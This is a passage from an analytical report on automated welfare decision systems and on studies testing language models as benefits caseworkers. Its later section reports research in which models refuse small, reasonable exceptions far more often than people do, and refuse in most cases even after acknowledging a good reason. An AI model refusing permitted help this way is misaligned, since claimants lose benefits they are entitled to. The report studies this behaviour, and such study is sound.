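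Software played a smaller part here than in Michigan. The authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which claims to check, but officials applied the repayment rule, and judges upheld it. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, approved the all-or-nothing approach for years even though it knew the consequences were disastrous, according to the committee quoted in NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). This is a problem for anyone who plans to grade an AI caseworker by the law as courts currently read it, because during those years the grader would have marked a demand for €9,000 as correct.

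Parliament's committee published its findings, *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), in December 2020. The government resigned the following month, having pledged at least €30,000 to each affected family (DutchNews.nl, 2021). In June 2025, ministers acknowledged the additional suffering of children whom the authorities had placed in care after the tax authority made unfair claims against their families (Government of the Netherlands, *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care*, 2025).

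### Arkansas and the hours of home care

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas visited disabled people at home and decided how many hours of help they should get with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, paid for up to 48 hours a week under its scheme for elderly people and 56 under its scheme for younger people. The state then merged the two schemes into one called ARChoices, ended the nurses' discretion and used an algorithm to set the hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. About 8,800 people were in ARChoices.

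Several of them sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43% and left them without enough care (Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, later said that about half of those in the programme had lost services (KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*). Both figures come from the claimants' side, and a cut doesn't prove a mistake, since nurses may have given some people more hours than they needed. But once nurses had lost their discretion, nobody at the assessment could give more help to a person who plainly needed more than the algorithm allowed.

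The judge decided the court case on a different question, whether the state had properly notified the public before adopting the new rule, as state agencies must. He found that the notice had not described the nature and significance of the change in method, and barred the state from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule correctly (Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*). He ruled in May 2018, more than two years after the state began using the algorithm. The state then adopted an emergency rule, which fixed the problem with the notice but gave no one more hours of care, and kept using the algorithm. The judge held the state in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned that decision by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

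Arkansas also had no good way to manage without the algorithm. While it was off, 870 applications piled up, leaving new applicants waiting for care, and 1,360 people were overdue for their annual assessment. Officials blamed the combination of the court's rulings and federal guidance.

### Australia's newer systems

Australian job seekers on benefits must do things such as attend appointments and apply for jobs. Before April 2022, if an official found that someone had repeatedly failed to do so without a reasonable excuse, the official had to cut or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law so that officials could spare, for example, a person who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

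Nobody changed the software, so when an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment automatically. The officials did not consider the new question either. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the system cancelled 964 people's payments this way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report on this system of penalties, concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. The agencies' own quality checks had missed the error. A checker who looked only at whether the official had judged the excuse fairly could have passed all 964 cases.

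The department paused these cancellations in July 2024, but the system then cancelled another 45 people's payments under a related section of the law. Deloitte finished a review in June 2025 and could give no assurance about the system's decisions. The agencies accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations, including one to keep cancellations paused until the software and procedures complied with the law.

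Australia has since taken discretion away from the people who assess older Australians for home care. An assessor enters information about a person's health, mobility and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which assigns a funding level. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so it is not a language model. Since November 2025, assessors have not been able to change its result. According to the Aged Care Guide, early official guidance included an override, but the department removed it before the launch. A Senate inquiry heard that the decision was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*).

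The Aged Care Guide reported 989 requests for review of decisions made by the aged-care assessment tool. On October 26, 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate. The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and used more than 200,000 assessments to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

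Nobody has yet shown how often the tool gets the funding level wrong, and the Ombudsman did not try to find out. The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently. This is a reasonable argument for using the tool, given how much examiners in other programmes differ, but a weaker one for forbidding corrections. The department could let assessors override the result if they give written reasons, and track how often they do.

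In late November a parliamentary committee also called for assessors to have the power to override the algorithm (Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026)). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review, which should report in the first half of that year.

Australia's disability insurance scheme is also moving towards budgets guided by a computer assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. In *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, Weisenberger (2026) reported in September that the algorithm still had to be validated. It is still unclear how far staff will be able to change its results.

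### Which repairs would have been enough?

Most of these systems had several faults at once. One way to separate them is to imagine repairing one and leaving the rest alone.

Moving the burden of proof back to the agency would have helped Mia. Better data would not have, since her tax record was already right. If the agency had used the average only to choose files worth checking, and not as proof of a debt, an official would have asked for her payslips, seen that she earned nothing while on benefit, and closed the file.

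In Michigan, fixing the data import would probably have prevented many of the false accusations. But anyone MiDAS wrongly accused for another reason would still have received the same unhelpful notice.

The Dutch mother would still have owed €9,000 even with perfect records, a clear letter and a prompt hearing. She needed a different rule, or at least an exception. Bovens and Zouridis had recommended hardship clauses for automated systems in 2002, partly for cases like hers. But the Australian cancellations show that putting discretion into the law isn't enough if the software doesn't allow for it.

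Poor notices and ignored complaints cause few wrong decisions directly. They mainly let wrong decisions go on for longer. Carney explained in his first decision why Robodebt was unlawful, but the government kept relying on averaging alone for another two years and eight months. The scheme was unlawful from the start, but it would have ended in 2017 if the agency had acted on that decision.

### What carries over to language models

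The systems in these cases were mostly fixed programs. The royal commission called Robodebt "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them (iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). A language model might do better. It could identify from Mia's file that she was a student with a summer job and request her payslips. Given the amended Australian law, it could assess whether cancelling a payment was appropriate without anyone rewriting the code. Someone would still have to supply the amended law, and the case system would have to allow the model to leave the payment in place.

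A language model could also do no better than the earlier system if an agency instructs it to treat average income as actual income, or connects it to an old calculator that does so. Mia would then get the same bill. Officials would need the same legal advice for a language model in 2026 as they needed in 2015.

Language models can also decide without all the facts, as Michigan's system did. Afane and colleagues' test showed this, though newer models may be better at avoiding it. Guessing is much worse when accusing someone of fraud than when answering a practice question.

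Notices written by a language model may fail in a new way. Michigan's notices explained too little, but a model could write Mia a clear, courteous letter that gives a false explanation of how $26,000 becomes a debt of $6,400, and she might well believe it. An agency that tests only whether people understand its letters would count this one as a success, so it also has to check that the explanation is true.

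Outside experts will find a language model harder to inspect than a program like Robodebt. The royal commission recommended publishing the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. This would work well for Robodebt, because anyone with the formula and Mia's payslips can work out what went wrong. But if an agency publishes every instruction it gives a language model, an outsider may still be unable to predict a particular decision. The outsider would need to run cases through the system, preferably many times each.

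Mistakes could also be harder to correct when a language model makes them. A fixed program that averages income does so for every claimant, so the agency can search its records for averaged debts and refund them all. A language model may make a mistake only when a claimant words something in a certain way. The agency may then be unable to search for everyone affected, and may have to decide thousands of claims again.

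### Failures and the tests that would have exposed them

In this table, an accuracy test compares the system's answers with those given by the agency's own rule. "Wrong rule" marks failures that no such test could have caught, because both sets of answers would have contained the same mistake. The entry for the two home-care algorithms is conditional because no court or inquiry has settled whether the formulas were wrong.

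| Failure | Test before launch | Would an accuracy test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt spread a year's income evenly over every fortnight | Recalculate the debts of students and casual workers from their payslips; get final legal advice on averaging | No: wrong rule |
| Robodebt left people to disprove their debts | Send trial letters, then find out whether the people who didn't reply really owed anything | No: wrong rule |
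| The Australian government ignored its tribunal losses | Send a mock ruling through the agency and see whether it reaches someone who can stop the scheme | No: it covers decisions, and this happened afterwards |
| MiDAS accused people of fraud with information missing | Rerun closed cases with some records removed and count the fraud findings | Yes, if testers scored fraud findings separately |
| Michigan's notices did not explain the accusation | Ask former claimants to read a notice, then explain the accusation and how to appeal | No: it ignores the notice |
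| The Dutch tax authority reclaimed whole allowances over small mistakes | Enter claims with one small mistake and compare its size with the sum reclaimed | No: wrong rule |
| Arkansas cut home-care hours and gave nurses no say | Have nurses assess the same people without seeing the algorithm's result, then investigate the largest cuts | No, if the formula was a wrong rule |
| Arkansas built up a backlog when the algorithm was off | Switch the software off in one office for a week | No: it assumes the software is running |
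| Australian software cancelled payments after the law had made this optional | Enter a job seeker who has no excuse but for whom cancelling would be pointless | Only if testers used the amended law; against the old one, no: wrong rule |
| Australian aged-care assessors cannot correct a result they think is wrong | Have clinicians assess the same people independently, and try to enter a correction | No, if the formula is a wrong rule |

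## Can language models apply benefit rules with their written exceptions?

Robodebt and the Dutch allowance system faithfully applied bad rules. Good rules often include written exceptions for unusual cases. An AI caseworker that applies every clause of such a rule doesn't need discretion to treat an unusual claimant fairly.

### One rule with four clauses

An invented rule for food aid requires adults to work at least 20 hours a week (A), unless they care for a child under six (B). The childcare exemption doesn't apply if another adult already has it for that child (C). Anyone whom a doctor has certified as unfit for work is exempt, whatever their family situation (D).

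Marcus works 12 hours a week and looks after his four-year-old daughter. His wife already has the exemption for her. He also has a doctor's certificate for a back injury. Taking the clauses in order:

- A: He works 12 hours, so he doesn't meet the requirement.
- B: He cares for a child under six, so he is exempt.
- C: His wife has that exemption, so he is not exempt after all.
- D: A doctor has certified him as unfit for work, so he is exempt and keeps his benefit.

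The whole rule fits on one line:

Marcus keeps the benefit if: A or (B and not C) or D

A caseworker who stopped reading after B would also have paid Marcus, but would have been right only by luck. The same caseworker would wrongly pay his neighbour, who has the same family arrangement but a healthy back. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, call this mistake silent scope omission and warn that tests which score only the final answer can reward it.

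Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 combinations, of which 13 qualify for the benefit. A caseworker who forgot D would wrongly deny the benefit in three combinations, and one who forgot C would wrongly award it in one. An evaluator could write all 16 files in an afternoon, whereas a random sample of real claims might include very few people for whom C or D changed the outcome.

### A test built from nested exceptions

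Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on rules of this kind in *Confidently Wrong*. They wrote 225 scenarios in four domains. Two domains covered real requirements for British citizenship, knowledge of English and knowledge of life in the UK. The other two were invented: a law on certifying spacecraft crews and a construction-insurance policy modelled on real clauses. Each model received the full rules and a tidy list of facts, and answered whether the person qualified or the policy paid out.

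The strongest models got every citizenship scenario they attempted right. Those rules give several ways to qualify but have few nested exceptions. The spacecraft law has more, which makes it closer to Marcus's rule. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a licence. Those aged 60 or older are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 got all 68 spacecraft scenarios right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 61. All seven of Opus's mistakes were wrongful denials. In one, it denied a 59-year-old who had no licence but was plainly exempt with 1,000 hours. Opus seems to have treated the 1,000-hour exemption as though it also depended on age.

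The researchers then ran each of the seven scenarios ten times. Opus was wrong in all 70 attempts, so a majority vote among the runs would not have helped.

Another prompt told Opus to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful denials fell from seven to four, but wrongful awards rose from zero to 20. For example, Opus approved people with 499 flight hours when the law required 500. Its score fell from 61 to 44. An agency might accept some wrongful awards to prevent wrongful denials, but with this prompt it would have to accept 20 wrongful awards to prevent three wrongful denials.

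Simpson and colleagues tested only one such prompt, and GPT-5.4 got only one fewer scenario right with it, so a different wording or model might do much better. The result is still a good reason to rerun the whole test after changing an AI caseworker's instructions, even if the change was meant to fix only one kind of mistake.

### The same name, different answers

In April the researchers repeated the spacecraft test with the same prompt and software. Claude Opus 4.6, still under the same name, now got 67 of 68 right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. On the insurance policy, GPT-5.4 missed two of 58 scenarios in March and none in April, even with 16 scenarios added. Simpson and colleagues found no announcement of a new version that would explain the changes. They couldn't retest GPT-5.3 because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

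Sonnet's two extra mistakes could be ordinary variation. Opus's improvement is much harder to explain that way, since it had failed those seven scenarios all 70 times. A hidden difference in the test setup could also have affected the results. The researchers had earlier reported that GPT-5.3 got three of 11 insurance scenarios right, then found that their software had cut off some of its answers and that the true score was seven. They also withdrew a finding about reasoning effort that they couldn't reproduce.

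An agency that had approved Opus on its March results would have been using a noticeably different system within weeks, without being told. Opus had improved, but Sonnet's score shows that the agency couldn't count on improvement. It could protect itself by keeping a private set of test files and rerunning them on a schedule. It should compare the results file by file, because a total can stay at 61 while seven different people lose their claims.

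### How far to trust the study

All three authors work for Aethis, which develops the rules engine that the paper recommends and is piloting it in UK immigration work. The engine scored 225 out of 225, but the answer key came from the engine's own encoding of the rules, so the score shows only that the engine followed its code.

Both domains with deeply nested exceptions are synthetic, and a non-lawyer wrote the insurance scenarios. These rules suit a test of pure logic, because no model can have memorised the answers. They are a weaker guide to how well models apply benefits law, where a model may know the programme well or may remember rules that have since changed.

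By April, Claude Opus 4.7 had full marks on both synthetic domains. The researchers responded with 20 harder insurance scenarios, on which four model configurations scored between 18 and 20. Three of the four made the same mistake, wrongly finding that the policy covered a loss. These models already have successors. The results suggest that strong models can usually follow a chain of exceptions when given the right rules and all the facts, though a few persistent errors may remain.

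### Answering the public's questions about food aid

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well models advise the public, the first of the four roles described earlier. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, wrote 459 scenarios about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food-aid programme. Policy experts validated a scoring rubric of about seven criteria for each scenario. The published scores use 230 of the scenarios.

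A typical scenario starts with a short question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP in Indiana. The size of the bonus and how often the employer pays it come out only in conversation. One language model plays the client, and another marks the advice. Vals AI compared single answers with conversations, each with and without web search. The first version of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, from June 2026, produced quite different averages from the current one:

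| Condition | June version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Single answer with web search | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Conversation with web search | 56.3% | 58.4% |

In the current version, conversation adds 24.5 percentage points, far more than web search. In the June version it added seven, about the same as web search. A different mix of models can't explain the difference, because individual models' scores changed too. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 53.1% on single answers in June and 36.6% in the current version. Vals AI gave no reason for the change in either version. Conversation helps in both, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how the benchmark works.

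Some of that gain also comes from the client. In a sample conversation that Vals AI published, the client asks how long leftover benefits stay on a card in Missouri. The model gives a long answer without asking her any questions. She then sends five detailed follow-up questions, including what date 274 days after May 10 would be. Real claimants may be less persistent, so an agency should measure separately how often a model asks for a fact it needs.

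The model in that conversation interpreted the rule adequately. Federal law lets states choose between two ways of expiring old benefits, and the model couldn't determine which one Missouri uses, partly because the state password-protects its policy memos. It told the client to plan for the stricter one, which was the right one according to the rubric. Its advice met three of the five criteria.

### What the leaderboard measures

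On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90%. GPT-6 Sol scored 57%, ten points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so an agency can't assume that upgrading to a newer model will improve its service. Opus 5 took an average of 30 minutes per question, longer than most people would wait for a chatbot.

These percentages are shares of rubric criteria met, so 77% does not mean that 77% of clients got a correct answer. With seven criteria per question, the top-scoring model missed one or two on average. Every miss lowers the score equally, although missing an exemption could make an eligible person give up and missing a reminder to keep screenshots might do no harm.

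The AI judge is another source of error. In a small comparison, its ratings matched the experts' on 80.6% of the criteria. It marked 15 criteria as failed that the experts had passed, and seven as passed that they had failed, so the published scores may be slightly too low.

Questions about denials had the lowest average of any topic, 41.2%, across the 12 models that Vals AI compared in all four conditions. But there were only three such questions, so one badly written rubric could account for the result. On 14 questions from people contesting a denial or the end of their benefits, the average was 57.3%, almost the same as for the whole test. These are too few questions to show whether models are especially bad at handling denials or good enough at it. An agency planning to use a model for this work would need to write many more questions.

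Some of the models' remaining mistakes may come from missing information about an exception. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino asked several generations of models whether someone with $10,000 in savings could get SNAP. Older models tended to answer "probably not". GPT-5 and others of its generation correctly answered that it depended on the state, since 37 states had no limit on savings. This is only one question, but the earlier answer could have discouraged eligible people in those states from applying.

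### Asking the right questions

*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces BeNYfits, a direct test of fact-gathering. It uses plain-English requirements for 82 benefits in New York City and simulated households of up to six people. The model asks one question at a time, chooses when to stop, and then decides which of several benefits the household qualifies for.

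GPT-4o, told to reason step by step, averaged 35.7 on F1, which penalises both wrong answers and missed ones, while random guessing would have scored 36.3. One of the researchers did the same task by hand for 39 decisions and got about 90% right. GPT-4o and the other models often stopped asking questions too early, or asked only about the person they were talking to when a benefit might depend on someone else in the household. They also asked whether income was below $69,900, when asking for the actual income would have helped with several benefits at once.

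The researchers then had GPT-4o write a short program for each benefit before the conversation. The program starts with no facts. When it reaches a line that needs one, such as the applicant's age, it stops, and the language model asks for it and records the answer. The program then runs again with the new fact, repeating this process until it reaches a decision. This raised the average F1 score to 55.6 with about the same number of questions.

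All of that improvement came from the 25 households meant to resemble the city's population, where the score rose from 20.9 to 60.8. On the other 56 households, which were chosen to cover every path through the rules and so better test rare exceptions, the score stayed at 50.4. For these households, the program made fewer wrongful awards but more wrongful denials, finding only 39% of the benefits that people qualified for, down from 46%.

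GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, and newer models appear to have no published BeNYfits scores. The test is well worth repeating on them because its answers come from checkable rules and it scores the decision itself.

### Leaving the decision to a rules engine

A rules engine is software that applies rules written as code. Simpson and colleagues recommend using a language model to help write the code in advance, then using the engine to make each decision. When a claim arrives as ordinary text, a model also has to read it and enter the facts.

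*PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes a working tool for staff at behavioural health organisations. GPT-4 extracts a person's age, monthly income and savings, and fixed formulas then assess whether the person is likely to qualify for benefits. The designers used formulas because GPT-4 on its own might rely on outdated or incorrect rules.

If the engine encodes Marcus's rule correctly and has the right facts about him, it will account for the doctor's certificate every time, in both March and April. It can also show which clause decided the case. Simpson and colleagues limit their guarantee to this last step. If the engine has the wrong source text, or code that doesn't match the text, it will give the same wrong answer every time.

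The design works best when the facts are already on record. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) encodes a California hearing decision about a man who lived alone and received $900 in unemployment benefits every two weeks. The county stopped his SNAP food aid because his income was over the limit for one person. The decision records that nobody in the household was disabled or over 60, which matters because SNAP treats such households' income differently. Software can settle a case like this by looking up a few facts and comparing the man's income with the limit.

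A good engine also has to handle missing facts. Suppose Marcus's file shows his hours and his daughter, but nothing about his wife's exemption or his health. An engine that treats a blank as "no" will pay him under clause B, for the wrong reason. An engine that can record "unknown" will leave the case undecided and identify that asking about a doctor's certificate could settle it, because if he has a certificate, his wife's exemption no longer counts.

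*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, requires different responses to a failed call to the model, a badly formatted reply, an unclear judgement and a fact that is truly unknown. If a busy server made a call fail and the software recorded "no certificate", Marcus could lose his food aid.

### When the facts are vague

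Suppose a woman tells PeerCoPilot, "I've got about two thousand put by, but half of it is my sister's." The formula takes a single number for her savings, so the language model has to choose one, and that choice may determine whether she seems eligible.

Handschuh and colleagues recommend accepting a fact only on evidence that the rules can check, such as a quotation that appears in the document. This would catch a model that invented the two thousand dollars, but it would not establish whose money it is.

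Denise's claim is harder still. If the engine has one box for "had a reasonable alternative to quitting", whoever fills in the box decides the claim. It helps to split the box into smaller questions, such as whether the employer offered another shift and whether someone else could have stayed with her father. But the questions will cover only the alternatives that the engine's designers thought of. Chen and colleagues deliberately left open-ended standards like "reasonable alternative" out of the rule format they developed.

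Simpson and colleagues' own results suggest that an engine helps with rules that have several parts. They used cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 extract the facts for the engine. On three tasks with such rules, this combination got 96 of 99 cases right, compared with 75 for Sonnet alone and 88 for Claude Opus 4.7 alone. The researchers chose these tasks because they suited the engine, and had seen the test cases while tuning it, so the results probably overstate its advantage.

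On six randomly chosen tasks, Opus combined with the engine got 94.6% right and Opus alone got 93.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of these tasks depended on a single judgement, and in such cases the engine mostly passes along the model's answer. Over all nine tasks, the combined system made 49 mistakes in 949 cases.

### When the code is wrong

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, checked nine benchmarks in which AI systems apply written rules. In one tax benchmark, the program that produced the official answers left out an instruction to enter zero whenever a subtraction gave a negative result. For one taxpayer who owed $703, the program subtracted 8,192 from 7,102, carried −1,090 forward and calculated a refund of $387. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of the 300 official answers.

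Another program passed its test because two mistakes cancelled out. Alice could claim a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father. The program left out Alice's own exemption and counted her father's twice, so it reached the correct total of $4,000. The same code would give no exemption to a taxpayer with no dependants, an error an agency would miss if it checked the code only against Alice's case.

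Mistakes like these also make models look worse than they are. One scoring program in the audit deleted decimal points, so it read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. When Xiao and Cai fixed it, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, although the answers themselves were unchanged. An evaluator who sees a surprisingly low score should read some of the failed answers before attributing it to the model.

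Language models can help write the code, but they become less reliable as the rules get more complicated. Chen and colleagues had models turn 2,290 legal provisions into trees of rules and exceptions. The models were good at finding the relevant words but often attached an exception to the wrong rule, and accuracy fell sharply as exceptions were nested more deeply. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* reports older experiments with SNAP and Medicaid rules, which also worked better when the policy logic was simple. The people who draft the code may also simplify it on purpose. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) notes that short online benefits calculators may be easier to use than the official forms but less accurate about who qualifies.

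### Testing both designs

An engine does not fully protect an agency from silent changes, because the language model that reads the claims can still change. Simpson and colleagues tested this on 94 cases about whether evidence counted as hearsay. With the same engine and rules, 90.4% of answers were right when Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and 86.2% when Opus 4.7 did, even though Opus was better than Sonnet when each model did the task alone.

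The agency therefore needs to test the model and the code separately. To test the code, it can enter the correct facts for all 16 versions of Marcus's case. To test the model, it can provide 16 messy letters and phone transcripts containing the same facts, and compare what the model extracts with what they say. Some letters should leave out a fact, to see whether the model asks for it or guesses.

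The agency should also test a language model alone on the same letters. Handschuh and colleagues report cases in which a model alone did as well as a combination or better. The agency may find that an engine helps with income limits and exemptions but adds nothing to decisions about good cause.

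## What do language models do when a rule fits the case badly?

Rule-makers can't foresee every case, so even a rule with many written exceptions will fit some people badly. A caseworker who meets such a person can depart from the rule, refuse to do so, or pass the case to someone with the power to waive it. Researchers have mostly tested whether language models choose the first or second option, leaving out the third.

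### One dollar over the limit

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, put ten such cases to people and to language models. In one, a welfare counsellor can give a family food stamps today if its gross monthly income is $150 or less. Otherwise, the benefits can take up to 45 days to arrive. The family is over the limit by $1 to $250, depending on the version of the case, and the counsellor must answer yes or no.

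The researchers recruited 303 American adults online in December 2024. Each person answered all ten cases, at one of six levels of severity picked at random, so about 50 people judged each version. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, all from 2024 or 2025, answered all 60 versions.

When a family was $1 over the limit for food stamps, 79.1% of people approved them. When a friend wanted flour for no more than $10 and the cheapest bag cost $10.01, 92.3% bought it. People became stricter as the excess grew. While 59.6% would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles beyond a restaurant's ten-mile limit, only 9.4% would go 15 miles beyond it.

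The models mostly refused, no matter how small the excess was. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 versions, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48.

People's answers were less orderly than these figures suggest, because the researchers reordered the levels afterwards so that human refusals always fell from one level to the next. People were more willing to help a family on $226 than one on $201, and more willing to accept an essay two and a half hours late than one 30 minutes late. These differences may be due to chance, since about 50 people answered each version. The food-stamp question also left out the word "today", so some people who said yes may have meant that the family would get its benefits within 45 days.

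### Attempts to make the models more flexible

DiSorbo and colleagues first told several models to reason from a particular ethical theory. When asked to judge the flour purchase by its consequences, GPT-4o answered that spending the extra cent might upset the friend. When asked to think about virtue, it refused out of respect for the friend's wishes. Its arguments fit the assigned theories, but it used both to defend the limit.

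Step-by-step reasoning helped a little. It reduced the average gap between GPT-4o mini's refusal rate and people's from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, worked much better. The examples were people's answers to the ten cases, with or without their explanations. The table shows the average gap between models' and people's refusal rates, in percentage points.

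| Extra training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, from a different case | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations helped GPT-4o a lot, although its training included only 50 per case. Gemini did slightly better with answers alone. The last row is the most useful to an agency because it suggests that training on one kind of exception carries over to others. GPT-4o's fine-tuning results cover only four or five of the ten cases because OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for the rest.

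An agency could train a model on its own officials' explanations in the same way, but the model would also learn the officials' bad habits. Boston's housing clerks, for example, could have given persuasive reasons for treating a favoured applicant's case as an emergency.

A small gap between a model and the public can also be bad for claimants. Suppose half the public would approve a family on $176 and half would refuse. A model could match the public perfectly by approving such families at random half the time, but each family's outcome would then depend on chance, even if each member of the public had a settled view. When DiSorbo and colleagues set the randomness in the fine-tuned models' output to its minimum, the models generally either always approved or always refused at a given level. Families in the same position would then get the same answer, but the gap would grow wherever the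 public was split.

### Recognising a good reason and refusing anyway

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, ran a related test on newer models, including versions of Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. In each of 1,290 invented requests, a user wanted help getting round a rule set by an authority such as a landlord, employer or government. In some requests, the rule was sound and the model should have refused. In the others, there was a good reason not to follow the rule. For example, the authority had no right to make it or was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling case for an exception.

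The models refused 75.4% of the requests where there was a good reason not to apply the rule, although they engaged with the reason in 57.5% of cases. An AI caseworker might similarly write a thoughtful paragraph about a family's hardship and then turn the family down. An evaluator who graded only the paragraph would overestimate the caseworker's flexibility.

The 75.4% figure is a poor estimate of how often these models would refuse to make an exception as caseworkers. The users wanted to evade a rule, and Pattison and colleagues deliberately left out requests for help with a complaint or with finding a lawyer. A model may have good reasons not to help someone deceive a landlord, but those reasons wouldn't apply to an official with the power to waive a deadline.

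### Models and federal judges

Judges make a better comparison than the public, because they know the law and have the power to interpret it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. Everyone decided an appeal against a war-crimes conviction, but the details of the case varied. An earlier ruling pointed towards either upholding or overturning the conviction, and the defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The earlier ruling was legally relevant, though not binding, and the defendant's later attitude was meant to be irrelevant.

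The judges gave the earlier ruling little weight and were more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o, which decided the case 100 times, followed the ruling whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, as the students did. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the ruling supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while most of the judges overturned it.

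Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, but it mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation only to dismiss it. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges look beyond the formal law to morality and policy. It still upheld the conviction every time and used policy arguments to defend the rule, much as it used ethical theories to defend the price of flour. In 12 of 14 further runs with various models and settings, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

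A war-crimes appeal is very different from a benefits case. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger has suffered $750,000 in pain and other harm in a car crash. Nebraska law would award the full amount, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The crash happened in one of these states, and both the driver and the passenger lived in the other. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

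In half of the versions, the court sits in Wyoming, where a clear rule tells it to use the law of the place where the crash happened. In the other half, it sits in South Dakota, which has a standard, a looser test that calls for judgement. Under that standard, the court must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to mean the state where both people lived.

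The judges followed the law, as the designers defined it, 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each followed it in all 200 runs. Older models ranged from 50% to 92%. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, so its 50% score doesn't suggest guessing. It may have applied the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the court's rule was.

The judges' 52% also reflected more than chance. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, and they avoided it more often under the loose standard than under the clear rule. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges thought the cap was unjust to a badly injured woman. They also doubt that all the judges who didn't give the expected answer under the South Dakota standard were wrong. One judge chose Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in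 Kansas, and thought the shared home state was trivial by comparison. The standard arguably allows that reading.

GPT-5's perfect score under the standard therefore means it always gave the answer the designers expected. A system like that would work well for most people claiming unemployment benefits under a standard such as "good cause". But the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 would recognise an unusual case that deserved a different reading.

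### When there is no clear rule

Caseworkers sometimes have to compare people's needs without a formula that gives the answer. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave language models this task, using records of homeless households in St. Louis. Two models compared households in pairs and chose which of each pair needed intensive help more. The researchers combined these choices into a ranking, then repeated the whole process.

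The two rankings from the same model should have been nearly identical, but their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their agreement with the city's official vulnerability scores was lower, from −0.20 to 0.22. The answers that most influenced a ranking also changed from run to run, and some of them were blank.

A model whose results differ from the official scores may still be right, because researchers have criticised those scores as biased and too simple, and the scores did little to predict which families and young people got intensive help. Inconsistency between runs is a more serious fault, because the same model could put different families at the top of the list when nothing about them has changed.

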